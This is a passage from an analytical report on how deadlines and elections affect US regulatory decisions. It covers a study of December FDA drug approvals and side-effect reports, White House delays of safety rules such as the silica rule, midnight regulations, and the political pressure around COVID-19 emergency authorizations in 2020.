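The number of reports also depends on how many people take a drug, so a safe drug with ten million users can easily collect more reports than a dangerous one with ten thousand. For the American drugs, Cohen and colleagues adjusted for popularity by sorting them into ten bands by number of prescriptions in a national household survey. They also adjusted for priority status and the number of generic drugs the FDA approved in the same month. The survey is a poor guide to the use of drugs given mainly in hospital, and some drugs had no match in it.

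With those adjustments, the gap for drugs approved in December grew to 41%. The table shows the American results for each date, as the approximate percentage of additional reports compared with other drugs.

| Approval date | All reports | Serious reports | Reports of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 41% | 29% | 24% |
| Last ten days of a month | 19% | 16% | 9% (10% level only) |
| Week before Thanksgiving | 223% | 219% | 226% |
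| Week before Lunar New Year | 34% (not significant) | 66% | 67% |

The Thanksgiving figures are suspiciously large. They are based on fewer than a hundred drugs, and it is hard to believe that a long weekend causes five times as much harm as the end of the year.

The bottom row is more troubling. Drugs approved in the week before Lunar New Year had 67% more reports of deaths and 66% more serious reports, although American regulators have no reason to hurry then. Both differences are significant at the 5% level and larger than the December effect. Cohen and colleagues write that their results hold for serious reports, but they don't discuss the Lunar New Year result. If the method can find a large effect in a week when nobody was rushing, some of its other effects may be spurious too. The December result is less vulnerable to this problem because it draws on several times as many drugs, but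 its true margin of error must be wider than the reported one.

The size of the December effect also depends on the statistical model. The main analysis uses the logarithm of the number of reports, which limits the influence of the most heavily reported drugs. In a Poisson model, which gives those drugs more weight, American December drugs had about twice as many reports as other drugs, and the European difference was not significant. Journalists covering the early draft also wrote "twice". A few drugs with very many reports probably account for much of the difference between 23% and 100%.

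Each December drug also had about 10% more reports when December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that a heavier December workload leads to worse reviews. But if the FDA is right about the years before 1992, the heaviest Decembers were mostly in the 1980s. The American reports begin in 2004, so the analysis misses those drugs' first decade or two on the market.

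### Were these drugs riskier to begin with?

Drugs approved in December might have more reports because they were more difficult cases. Cohen and colleagues tested this in several ways besides comparing drugs for the same disease. They called a drug chemically novel if its molecule was less than 33% similar to every existing drug, and they checked whether it was the first to act on a particular biological target. December drugs were no more likely to be novel by either measure. Drugs approved in the US at the end of a month were 2.5 percentage points more likely to be chemically novel, but that result is borderline.

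Drugs approved in December had not spent longer under review either, which counts against the idea that reviewers leave their hardest cases until the end of the year.

The researchers used the calculated due dates of 1,890 American drugs to check whether companies were timing risky applications for an easy December review. The due dates did not cluster in December, and drugs due that month had about 12% fewer reports than others, so there was no sign that companies were timing dangerous drugs for December.

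That estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 41% fewer reports to 31% more. It also uses due dates that are two months too early for entirely new drugs from late 2012 onwards, because they leave out the 60-day check. The estimate counts slightly against the theory that December reviews are lax. The FDA approves many drugs in the month they are due, so a drug due in December is more likely than others to be approved in December. If hurried reviewers were missing dangers that month, the drugs due then should also have somewhat more reports.

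The most detailed outside criticism came from Koblitz (2020), a food and drug lawyer, in *Everyone's a Critic*. The paper's early draft counted boxed warnings and withdrawals as well as side-effect reports. Koblitz objected that the FDA often includes a boxed warning deliberately when it approves a drug, having decided that the benefits outweigh the danger. This is a good objection to counting boxed warnings, and the later version of the paper relies on side-effect reports alone.

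Koblitz also argued that an approval passes through several layers of review, so the FDA may have settled the safety questions long before December. That is probably true of the main trial results. But staff usually settle the label last, and Cohen and colleagues point out that a hurried reviewer could approve too high a dose or fail to warn about a dangerous drug combination.

Koblitz also complained that the authors don't say how many drugs won approval only on a second, third or fourth attempt. This could matter a great deal, because the FDA has already found something wrong with those drugs. If they tend to win approval late in the year, they could produce a December effect without any rushing, and the checks on novelty would miss them.

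No independent team appears to have repeated the analysis. The economics index IDEAS lists three papers that cite Cohen and colleagues, none about drugs. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 10,000 records and found only 15 studies that met its criteria. Ten of these mainly measured how fast the FDA decided, and more than half came from two research programs. The review doesn't include the December study.

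### The estimate of 1,400 deaths

Cohen and colleagues estimated how many deaths the December rush might cause. They started with 77 approvals each December in the United States and the EU, and an average of 1,200 adverse-event reports for a drug approved in any other month. If December drugs have 20% more reports, the excess is 77 × 1,200 × 0.20, or about 18,500. In the American data, 7.6% of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year. At $885,000 per life, a low figure based on past federal compensation, the loss is about $1.2 billion a year. Under other assumptions, the estimate rises to 9,000 deaths and $8 billion.

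The calculation assumes that hurried reviews caused the whole 20%. It also counts every additional report of a death as an additional death caused by the drug, which could make the estimate too high or too low. Applying the same formula to the 95% interval for the American figure gives a range from zero to about 3,600 deaths.

The figure of 77 approvals is puzzling because the sample totals imply only about 44 each December, 14 American and 30 foreign, even with the Asian countries included. With 44 approvals, the estimate falls to about 800 deaths. The foreign total can also count the same drug once for each country that approved it.

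Other choices make the estimate cautious. Cohen and colleagues count only the excess reports because they assume that a careful reviewer would still have approved every December drug, perhaps with a better label or a safer dose. If a careful reviewer would have refused some of those drugs, all the deaths they caused should count. The 20% also comes from the model that limits the influence of heavily reported drugs. That model implies 240 extra reports per drug, while a model of the raw American counts gives 2,642. Because the plausible inputs vary so widely, the figure of 1,400 shows only that the toll could be large.

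Cohen and colleagues have no data on the patients who benefited from the rush, so they don't claim that it does more harm than good. They present the loss as the minimum benefit that hurried approvals would need to bring. If reviewers would have approved the drugs anyway, as the estimate assumes, that benefit is mostly earlier access, perhaps by a few weeks. A few weeks could save many lives if the drug treats a fatal disease, but would matter much less for most drugs. They suggest a monthly cap on approvals or a second review after the holidays, neither of which would delay patients' access by much.

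### Year-end spending and enforcement

The evidence that a year-end rush lowers quality is stronger for government purchasing. Many US agencies lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the fiscal year in September. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that federal agencies spend 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week before it. In a 2013 version of the paper, they reported that information technology projects from the end of the year were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to be rated below the middle of the quality scale.

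The research on federal technology spending also includes a comparison that the drug studies lack. One federal agency can carry unspent technology money into the next year, and it had neither a year-end spike in technology spending nor a drop in quality. A single agency may be unusual in other ways, but the comparison makes it harder to argue that year-end projects are inherently worse.

The buyers in the purchasing study, though, stood to lose money if they missed their deadline, while a drug regulator loses nothing on January 1. The study therefore supports the claim that hurrying lowers quality more strongly than the claim that an informal deadline is enough to make people hurry.

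The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, is a closer parallel. It reports its performance to Congress for a year ending in September, and it files twice as many enforcement cases that month as in other months, according to Texas McCombs' *Securities Watchdogs Bark More, Bite Less*. Donelson, Kubic and Toynbee found in *The SEC's September Spike* that staff reach the higher number by pursuing simpler cases and agreeing to lighter penalties. If drug reviewers also chose their easiest files in December, drugs approved that month should be safer than average, and a comparison of side-effect reports would understate the harm from hurrying.

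## US safety rules before and after presidential elections

This section covers regulations rather than product approvals. A federal agency writes a rule, such as a limit on the dust that workers may breathe, and the White House has to clear it before it is issued. Workers keep breathing the dust while the rule is under review, whereas a new drug cannot hurt patients while the FDA is still reviewing it. An election can therefore do harm by delaying a safety rule as well as by rushing an approval, as many people feared would happen with COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

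### How the White House reviews a rule

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is a small part of the White House's budget office. A 1993 executive order by President Clinton requires most agencies to send it their "significant" rules, including any with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. OIRA examines each rule's economic analysis, asks other departments for comments and checks that the rule fits the president's priorities.

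The order gives OIRA 90 days to review a rule. The budget director can extend a review once, by up to 30 days, and the head of the agency that wrote the rule can also request an extension. OIRA interprets extensions requested by agency heads as having no time limit and often asks agencies to request them, according to The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013). The 90-day limit hardly counts as a deadline in the sense used in the research on the FDA, a target time plus a penalty, because OIRA faces no penalty for being late.

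The official review period also starts only when the agency formally submits the rule. OIRA often reads drafts informally before then, and some agencies needed its permission to submit at all, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*. Some important rules then passed the official review in a day or two. The official figures can therefore leave out much of a delay.

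### Rules held back before the 2012 election

In 2013 Curtis Copeland, a consultant, studied the length of these reviews for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. ACUS's *Statement #18* (2013) reports that the average review took 50 days between 1994 and 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. The number of reviews that took more than 90 days nearly doubled, from 68 in 2010 to 133 in 2012.

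Copeland interviewed 14 people at 11 departments and agencies that had faced delays. Several senior employees said that reviews slowed in 2011 and 2012 because of concern about issuing costly or controversial rules before the November election. Claims Journal's *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (2013) reported their claim that the White House had told agencies not to issue such rules "unless deemed absolutely necessary", such as to meet a court deadline, or unless the agency could show that a rule was uncontroversial. A budget office spokeswoman replied that complex rules take time to get right.

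In a Washington Post investigation, which The Japan Times carried as *White House delayed rules before election* (2013), officials said the White House had instructed some agencies to hold back proposals for up to a year so that they would not come out before the election. Those months would not appear in OIRA's records. The administration had repeatedly said that any delays past the election were coincidental, but seven current and former officials told the Post that many were clearly political, according to an extract quoted by the Cato Institute.

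The timing of the peak fits this testimony. OIRA records the length of a review only when the review ends, so a rule that it held throughout 2012 and released in early 2013 raises the 2013 average. If staff had been waiting for the vote, the average would therefore be especially high just after the election.

But the backlog lasted too long for the election to be the whole explanation. In mid-May 2013, six months after President Obama won a second term, 51 rules had been under review for more than a year. The officials and other observers also blamed a shortage of OIRA staff and slow replies from other departments. OIRA had no confirmed head from August 2012, when Cass Sunstein left, until Howard Shelanski took over in June 2013. Under Shelanski, the number of rules pending for more than a year fell from 38 to 21 by March 2014, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of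 OIRA Reviews* (2014).

The 2012 slowdown was also much bigger than those in earlier campaigns. Patrick McLaughlin's *The consequences of midnight regulations and other surges in regulatory activity* (2010) lists average review times by year. In 1996 and 2004, the previous two years when a president sought re-election, reviews took about seven days longer on average than the year before, and the average was already rising in both periods. The 2012 average was at least 17 days above that of any year since 1994. This looks more like something the White House did in 2012, perhaps helped by a weak office, than a regular effect of elections.

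### The silica rule

Cutting stone or concrete releases fine silica dust, which causes lung cancer and silicosis, an incurable lung disease. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had not changed its limits on silica exposure since 1971. On February 14, 2011, it sent OIRA a proposal for stricter ones.

OIRA's 90-day review period ended in mid-May 2011, almost 18 months before the election, but it did not release the proposal until August 23, 2013, after 921 days. Safety+Health's *Washington Update* noted that the proposal closely resembled recommendations government scientists had made nearly 40 years earlier, and that the administration had not published its correspondence with OSHA about the review. Celeste Monforton, a public health lecturer who followed the rule, said nobody seemed to have an answer for what had happened during that time.

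The last 290 of the 921 days came after the election, so the campaign cannot have been the only reason for the delay. Industry opposition is the obvious alternative. During the review, OIRA met more than 30 industry groups and at least seven labor groups, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Delayed Rule to Protect Workers from Harmful Silica Dust* (2013). Sunstein also forwarded to the White House chief of staff an email from the head of a silica company, who questioned the science, and commented that the email was "worth a look". The two explanations overlap, since a campaign would want to avoid a rule that an industry is fighting.

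Monforton expected the White House to take even longer to review the final rule than the proposed one, because final rules usually take longer. OSHA sent it to the White House on December 21, 2015, and issued it 94 days later, on March 24, 2016. By then Obama was in his last year in office, and a long review could have left the rule to the next president, but no direct evidence shows that this is why the second review was so much faster.

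No published study appears to have measured how many people were hurt because an election delayed or hurried a rule, but a rough calculation is possible for silica. OSHA predicted that its silica rule would save more than 600 lives a year once fully in effect, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Labor Department announces final rule to improve U.S. workers’ protection*. The proposal spent 831 days, or about 2.3 years, in review beyond the 90-day limit. If each of those days postponed the final rule by a day, the delay would lead to almost 1,400 preventable deaths, most of them many years later because the diseases develop slowly. The election can account for only part of the delay, and the figure of 600 is a forecast by the agency that wanted the rule.

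Food safety rules were also delayed. In January 2011 Obama signed a law requiring that imported food meet American safety standards. The proposal to carry out that part of the law was under review at OIRA from November 2011 to July 2013.

### Midnight regulations

After a presidential election, an outgoing administration is under pressure to finish its rules before its term ends at noon on January 20. The rules it issues after Election Day are known as "midnight regulations". The name dates from the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency, when the government added 24,531 pages to the Federal Register, its official journal, in under three months.

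Page counts are a poor measure, because one long rule can fill hundreds of pages. McLaughlin instead counted the economically significant rules that agencies sent to OIRA each month from February 1981 to January 2009, a period with four handovers to a new president. Agencies normally sent about 7.4 a month, and they sent about 3.9 more in the months between an election and a handover, an increase of just over 50%. McLaughlin writes in the abstract that submissions "nearly double", but the increase in the paper's regressions is smaller.

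McLaughlin also tested whether OIRA spent less time on each rule in the midnight months, using data from 1994 onward, under the present review system. After adjusting for the number of rules and differences between presidential terms, McLaughlin found that reviews in those months were about 25 days shorter, half the usual length. McLaughlin thinks political pressure is a more likely cause than overwork, because OIRA can borrow staff from other agencies and extend its reviews.

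That estimate is based on only two handovers, in 2000–2001 and 2008–2009, and McLaughlin advises caution about the cause. Part of the drop may also be an artifact, because the averages seem to group rules by the month they reached OIRA and the data end in January 2009. A rule that arrived in December 2008 would then be included only if OIRA finished reviewing it within weeks, so the slow reviews would be missing. The 12 rules listed for January 2009 had an average review of 11 days, but no review that began that month could have lasted more than 20.

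A shorter review can be just as good, because, as McLaughlin points out, a rule can sit on someone's desk for 19 of the 20 days it is officially under review. In a later paper, summarized by the Mercatus Center, McLaughlin and Jerry Ellig tried to measure quality directly by scoring the economic analysis behind 30 rules from a single year. The six midnight rules averaged 26 points out of 60, and the other 24 averaged 34. This is some evidence of haste, but one or two bad analyses could produce much of the gap. A rule with a low score may also still protect people, because the score measures how well the agency justified the rule on paper.

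### Late but long in preparation

Public Citizen, a consumer group that generally favors stronger regulation, reached the opposite conclusion in *‘Midnight Rules’ Take Years to Cross the Finish Line*. It found that, among economically significant rules OIRA reviewed between 1999 and 2015, those finished during a transition had taken an average of 3.6 years to prepare, compared with 2.8 years for others. They had also spent 130 days in review, compared with 115.

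The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objected that Public Citizen had left out the fastest rules, which agencies issued before listing them in the government's public agenda. It counted at least 22 such rules since 2005. Public Citizen replied that including them would shorten the averages for both groups and leave the conclusion unchanged. That is true only if such rules are about as common in transitions as at other times.

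The two findings on review time can both be right. Public Citizen grouped rules by when they were finished, so a rule that left OIRA in December after a year there counts as a long review. McLaughlin seems to have grouped them by when they arrived. An outgoing administration probably both clears out old rules and pushes through the last new ones.

ACUS also examined late rules from administrations of both parties in *Midnight Rules*, and concluded that most had been under active consideration long before the election and that many were routine. This is good evidence that presidents do not invent most of these rules at the last minute, but it doesn't show that agencies took proper care in the final weeks.

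Midnight rules do not always strengthen protections. In December 2020, after President Trump lost the election, the Environmental Protection Agency decided to keep its existing limits on fine-particle air pollution. The agency lowered the main annual limit in March 2024, under President Biden, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2024 Regulatory Year in Review* (2025).

### The 2024–2025 handover

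For a long time, finishing a rule before January 20 was usually enough to save it. According to a study that McLaughlin cites, Clinton repealed only 9% of George H. W. Bush's midnight rules, and George W. Bush repealed only 3% of Clinton's. This protection became much less reliable in 2017, when Congress and Trump used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law, to repeal an unprecedented number of Obama's rules. The act gives a new Congress a fast way to overturn rules from roughly the last 60 working days of the old one.

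The Biden administration responded by rushing out rules earlier. An early estimate had put the start of the vulnerable period at May 22, 2024. Agencies published 66 significant rules that April, more than in any other month in the center's records, which begin under Ronald Reagan. No previous election year since 1996 had a comparable surge so early. The spike moved with the effective deadline, as it did at the FDA. However, this is only one election, and the first Trump administration did not hurry in the same way in 2020.

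Nobody can know the cutoff in advance because it depends on how many days Congress meets. By January 2025 the estimate had moved to mid-August, so the agencies had hurried to meet a date nearly three months earlier than necessary.

A second, smaller rush came at the end of Biden's term. Agencies planned 53 high-impact actions for December and January, 35 of them final rules, according to the center's *Biden’s Midnight Unified Agenda* (2024). They issue fewer than five in an average month. The plans included a rule on automatic emergency braking for heavy vehicles and one on the toxic solvent perchloroethylene, which came out on December 18.

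Trump froze pending rules on January 20, 2025. Two days later, 24 were still under White House review, according to E&E News' *Trump's regs freeze trips up Biden's green rules*. Congress and Trump overturned a record 22 Biden-era actions that year. Thirteen were rules from the end of Biden's term that fell within the usual period for such reversals, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026).

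Agencies issued 129 economically significant rules in 2024 and 44 in 2025, according to *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration’s First Year with RegStats* (2026). Some of that drop is because the president wanted fewer rules. But the Obama and Biden administrations issued only 54 and 70 in their first years, so a large drop after 2024 was likely whoever won.

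## Emergency authorizations for COVID-19 in the 2020 election year

In 2020 the FDA had to decide quickly on COVID-19 treatments and vaccines while President Trump was running for re-election. Trump told supporters that a vaccine could arrive "maybe before a special date", meaning the November 3 election. The FDA's usual review deadlines did not apply, because the agency was granting emergency use authorizations (EUAs). An EUA allows doctors to use an unapproved product, or an approved one for a new purpose, during a declared emergency.

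### A lower standard of evidence

To approve a drug fully, the FDA needs "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that the drug works. The standard for an emergency use authorization (EUA) is much easier to meet. The law, which the FDA (2020) quoted in its letter ending the authorization of hydroxychloroquine, requires that it be "reasonable to believe" that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. The agency must consider controlled trials only "if available", so it can authorize a drug that has none.

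The "may be effective" standard for emergency authorization makes sense when people are dying and there is no proven treatment, but it leaves officials a lot of discretion. Two competent reviewers can read the same small study and disagree about whether a drug meets the standard, so political pressure can determine the outcome without anyone breaking a rule.

The FDA set a higher standard for vaccines because they go mostly to healthy people and an injection can't be undone if better evidence later leads the agency to revoke the EUA. In June 2020 it said it would consider authorizing a vaccine that was at least 50% effective, according to the journal Science. WHYY's *FDA publishes vaccine guidelines opposed by White House* reports that the agency had used an EUA for a vaccine only once before, for anthrax in 2005.

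### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is a malaria drug that doctors also prescribe for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. On March 19 Trump said it "could be a game changer", and two days later he called for doctors to use it immediately. On March 28 the federal office that develops emergency medicines asked the FDA to authorize it and a close relative, chloroquine, for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. The FDA granted the authorization the same day.

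The FDA had little evidence that chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine worked against COVID-19. The drugs acted against the virus in laboratory cells. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement compared with an unspecified control group. In a French study, 20 patients who took hydroxychloroquine had less virus after six days than a comparison group, but the study was not randomized. The FDA reasoned that less virus might mean less illness, and that doctors already knew the drugs' side effects well.

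The FDA revoked hydroxychloroquine's emergency authorization on June 15, after 79 days. A randomized trial of 150 hospital patients had found that the drug cleared the virus no better than ordinary care, and a much larger trial had found no benefit for survival, length of stay or the need for a ventilator. The agency was also still receiving reports of serious heart problems.

Most of that evidence did not exist in March, as FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn said in a May letter defending the decision, quoted in BioSpace's *FDA Cancels Emergency Use Authorization of Hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19*. But the FDA could have caught one of the problems at the start, perhaps with another week or two of review. The case for the authorized dose relied on comparing the amount of drug that stopped the virus in a dish with the much higher amount that builds up in lung tissue. In May the agency's pharmacologists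 reexamined the same studies and concluded that this was the wrong comparison. The level of free drug reaching the virus would be far too low to stop it, and a dose high enough to work would be too toxic.

That haste is hard to attribute to the election, which was more than seven months away, when the pandemic was reason enough to hurry. There was political pressure, but it was not tied to a date. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel whose Democratic majority investigated the administration's response, found that television hosts were lobbying the White House and the FDA for the drug that month.

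The election came up later, when Peter Navarro, a trade adviser to Trump, and Steven Hatfill, a doctor volunteering in the White House, wanted the FDA to authorize hydroxychloroquine again for patients outside hospital. Hatfill drafted the request, and the Henry Ford Health System in Detroit submitted it on July 6. In early August Hatfill assured Navarro that case numbers would start falling within two weeks of the drug becoming available again, and asked whether that was not "about the same time that some sort of voting goes on". The FDA refused the request around August 10. By then it had trial results to cite, which it had lacked in March. Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, later said that some of Navarro's pressure had been inappropriate.

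### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma, the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, contains antibodies. FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn said the agency had struggled to persuade academic researchers to test it in randomized trials. From April the FDA instead let hospitals use it through a program led by the Mayo Clinic. The program collected data on patients but had no untreated group to compare them with.

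By the end of July the FDA was preparing to authorize plasma in the second week of August. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, and other officials objected that the evidence was too weak, so the agency decided to gather more. Trump reportedly told Collins, "You doctors are killing me," and wanted the authorization by Friday, August 21. The Republican convention started the following Monday, and Trump reportedly said "it doesn't matter" after that.

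On Friday, August 21, Hahn's chief of staff told the FDA's chief counsel that she wanted to be able to tell Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, that the plasma authorization was done. But the FDA missed the deadline. Peter Marks, who ran its center for vaccines and other biological products, was waiting for an analysis of new plasma samples. On Saturday Trump accused the agency on Twitter of stalling until after the election, and Hahn called to say that a decision was close or already made. Marks sent the results that evening, and the FDA authorized plasma on Sunday, August 23.

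In his email, Marks described a "35% improvement in survival" after a week among patients who received plasma rich in antibodies, compared with those who received weaker plasma. The figure applied only to patients under 80 who were not on a ventilator and had started treatment within three days of diagnosis. At a White House press conference that day, Hahn said that of 100 people sick with COVID-19, plasma would have saved 35.

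The 35% was a relative reduction in deaths. If 12 of 100 patients would die with weak plasma, a 35% reduction would save about four of them. Marks's wording made the mistake easy to make, since a survival rate that is already 88% cannot improve by 35%. Hahn apologized on Twitter the next day without clearing it with the administration, and conceded that the figure was relative. According to the Select Subcommittee, Trump and Alex Azar, the health secretary, never corrected their own versions. Azar's department had the FDA cancel its contract with the consultant who had advised Hahn to apologize.

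Even stated correctly, the result was weak support for an authorization. Every patient in the comparison received plasma, so it couldn't show that plasma was better than no plasma, and the benefit was for a narrow subgroup. The comparison was still fairer than most non-randomized ones, because doctors generally did not know how many antibodies a bag of plasma contained.

Later trials mostly found that plasma did not help. Britain's RECOVERY trial randomly assigned more than 11,000 hospital patients to plasma or usual care, and 24% of each group died within 28 days. However, an American trial in outpatients found that early treatment with antibody-rich plasma roughly halved hospital admissions. The FDA's analysis was therefore probably right that early treatment and high antibody levels mattered, but the agency had authorized plasma for hospital patients, and plasma did not help most of them.

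The convention clearly affected the timing and the press conference. It may not have changed the decision, because the FDA had been ready to authorize plasma two weeks earlier with less evidence. Without the convention, Collins might have won more time, perhaps enough for a proper trial. Doctors generally considered plasma safe, so the direct harm to patients was probably small. The greater harm was to trust in the FDA, weeks before the agency had to persuade people that it was not rushing a vaccine.

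### The dispute over two months of follow-up

During the summer, the FDA decided that a company seeking an EUA for a vaccine should have followed its trial participants for a median of at least two months after their last dose. Hahn said the agency based the period on the scientific literature and its own experience of when side effects appear, and informally told manufacturers about it while they were designing their trials.

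Under the rule, even the companies furthest ahead, Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, would not have the required data until after the election. They enrolled their first volunteers on July 27 and gave two doses three weeks apart. The first volunteers would therefore be two months past their second dose in mid-October, but half of all participants would not reach that point until the second half of November.

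In September the FDA sent its formal guidance to the health department and the White House for clearance. The Select Subcommittee later reconstructed what followed from texts, emails and an interview with Hahn. The subcommittee's Democratic majority opposed Trump, but Trump had appointed Hahn, and the sequence of events is well documented.

On September 18, Hahn's chief of staff expected to release the guidance the following Wednesday, in time for a Senate hearing. On Monday the 21st, it went to Paul Mango, a senior health department official, for a quick look. On Wednesday the 23rd, Meadows reportedly called Hahn during a meeting to say the White House would not sign off on the guidance because it would delay a vaccine. That evening, Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House "may or may not approve it".

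Over the weekend Marks sent Hahn the World Health Organization's proposed criteria, which required more safety data than the FDA did. On September 29 Marks warned that the uncertainty was doing more damage than either decision would, and suggested settling by the end of the day whether the guidance would go ahead. He also sent a colleague draft briefing papers for the October 22 meeting of the FDA's outside vaccine advisers. An appendix summarized what the agency had told manufacturers, including the two months of follow-up.

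That week seven former FDA commissioners publicly called for the release of the FDA's vaccine guidance. On October 5 an administration official confirmed that the White House had blocked it and said there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the requirement, according to WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House*.

The next day, October 6, the FDA posted the briefing papers. Hahn told the White House they were coming but did not ask for permission. Meadows called later that day to say the formal guidance was approved, and the FDA published that too. Trump called it "another political hit job". On October 16 Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, confirmed that the company could not apply before the third week of November.

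### Why the White House could not easily override the rule

The two-month rule was a data threshold, so the decision had to wait for a stated amount of evidence, whatever the date. The same kind of threshold could be used for releasing AI models. The White House delayed publication of the guidance, but this did not delay its effect because the companies had already built their trials around the two months. Marks said in an interview that they "know what we're expecting".

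To get a vaccine authorized before the election, the White House would have had to make the FDA lower a specific numerical requirement, and the change would have been public. Hahn objected to any edits because they "would be obviously reported and would further reduce vaccine confidence". Officials also could not have disguised the change as a scientific judgment, as they might have with plasma, for which the FDA had not said in advance what evidence would be enough.

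The companies also had little reason to help. In September, nine of them had pledged to apply only after showing safety and efficacy in a large final-stage trial. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb pointed out that drugmakers depend on the agency to vouch for their products. A company that won an EUA by going around the FDA would have had a vaccine that many people refused.

The rule could still have been broken, because FDA guidance is not law, briefing papers carry even less weight, and a president can fire a commissioner. The rule held partly because Hahn and Marks were willing to publish it without permission.

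### The ultimatum in December

Pfizer applied for its EUA on November 20. Britain authorized the vaccine on December 2, and Meadows called Hahn and Marks to his office the same day. The FDA's advisers met on December 10, and that evening Hahn told Meadows that the agency had decided to go ahead.

The next morning Trump tweeted that Hahn should get the vaccines out "NOW", and Meadows sent Hahn three texts asking for a call. Press reports said that Meadows told Hahn to resign if the FDA did not authorize the vaccine by the end of the day. Hahn himself said that Meadows was "very demonstrative", made an unfinished remark that might have been about Hahn's job, and hung up when Hahn asked him to explain it. The FDA issued the EUA that day.

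This was a real deadline, with a personal penalty for missing it, but it came after the decision and probably moved the paperwork forward by hours.

### Did Pfizer hold back its results?

Pfizer announced on November 9, six days after the election, that its vaccine was more than 90% effective. Trump immediately accused the company, the FDA and Democrats of holding back the news to deny him a win. If that was true, the election slowed the vaccine's timetable rather than speeding it up.

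Pfizer planned to stop its COVID-19 vaccine trial at 164 confirmed cases among participants, but an independent committee would review the data earlier, after 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases. Results based on few cases are less reliable, so the early reviews required higher efficacy. At 32 cases, the vaccine had to be at least 76.9% effective, so at most 6 of the cases could be in the vaccine group, with the other 26 in the placebo group (1 − 6/26 = 0.769).

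Outside experts criticized the planned interim analysis at 32 cases as too early, and Kathrin Jansen, Pfizer's head of vaccine research, said the FDA had "strongly recommended" changing it. The companies resisted at first because they feared it would take months to get from 32 to 62 cases, BioNTech's chief executive, Ugur Sahin, told Science. In October infections surged, and new cases in the trial rose from one or two a day to ten or more. Waiting for 62 cases would now take only a little longer and make the result more convincing.

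The companies asked the FDA to let them drop the interim analysis planned at 32 cases. While they waited, they stopped testing swabs from participants with symptoms and stored the swabs instead. If they had confirmed 32 cases before the FDA agreed, the protocol would have required them to report the result, and securities law might have required them to publish it. The FDA agreed on November 3, Election Day. By the time the lab had tested the stored swabs, there were 94 confirmed cases, which the committee reviewed on November 8.

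Pfizer had good reasons for wanting the larger number of cases. Its decision to store the swabs is harder to defend, because it ruled out a result before the election. Future of Capitalism's *Pfizer Vaccine Timeline* (2020), a blog post critical of the company, quotes the medical news site STAT as concluding that the original plan would probably have produced data in October. Those data would almost certainly have been favorable, since with a 90% effective vaccine only about 3 of the first 32 cases would be expected among the vaccinated, well within the limit of 6.

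Bourla said on October 27 that the trial had not reached 32 cases. *Pfizer accused of delaying vaccine results to sway 2020 election* (Demasi, 2025) cites a researcher who counted 63 cases up to October 22 in trial records that a court later ordered released. The article gets the date of the FDA's guidance wrong, so it needs some caution. Both counts could be right if Bourla meant only lab-confirmed cases and the records date each case from when the person fell ill.

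The accusation returned after the 2024 election through Philip Dormitzer, a senior vaccine scientist who had left Pfizer for its competitor GSK. According to GSK, Dormitzer asked for a transfer to Canada because he worried that the new administration might investigate him, and said, "Let's just say it wasn't a coincidence, the timing of the vaccine." GSK reported this to federal prosecutors in New York (Fierce Pharma, *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data until after 2020*, 2025).

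The House Judiciary Committee (2025) gave more of GSK's account in a letter enclosing a subpoena for Dormitzer. Dormitzer had allegedly said that Pfizer's three most senior research executives were involved in deliberately slowing the testing until after the election. He allegedly said that nobody had withheld finished results, and described what happened as "slowing down results before disclosure became necessary".

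That describes fairly exactly what Pfizer did with the swabs, which the company had openly explained in 2020, but the motive is disputed. Dormitzer denied the accusation in a letter to the committee, calling it a "false conspiracy theory", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells Congress He Didn’t Delay Covid Shot Data* (2025). A Pfizer spokesperson told Aboulenein and Erman of Reuters that science had driven the process, under the FDA's guidance. GSK's account is secondhand, and neither the prosecutors nor the committee appears to have published any findings.

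Bourla was under pressure not to look political. Sixty-five health experts wrote to Pfizer on September 25, and six days later he backed away from predicting an application in October, according to Penn LDI's *6 Days After Letter From 65 Top Health Experts, Pfizer Backs Off* (2020). Executives might have been relieved to avoid an announcement days before the vote, even if they did not want either candidate to win. Sahin and Jansen deny that the election played any part. GSK's account of Dormitzer's remarks contradicts them, but Dormitzer rejects that reading of what he said.

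Storing the swabs did not delay the vaccine, whatever the motive. Pfizer had to wait for two months of safety data anyway, and it applied in the third week of November, the timing it had given in mid-October. *Trump Baselessly Alleges COVID-19 Vaccine Announcement Was Delayed* (2020), from FactCheck.org, makes the same point. Because the vaccine was not delayed, any wrong Pfizer did was to voters rather than patients.

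### What the extra weeks cost and what they could detect

The two-month rule probably delayed the vaccine. Without it, and if Pfizer had kept its original plan for an interim analysis at 32 cases, the company might have applied at the end of October. The FDA took three weeks to act on Pfizer's actual application, so it might have authorized the vaccine around November 20 instead of December 11. That would still have been more than two weeks after the election.

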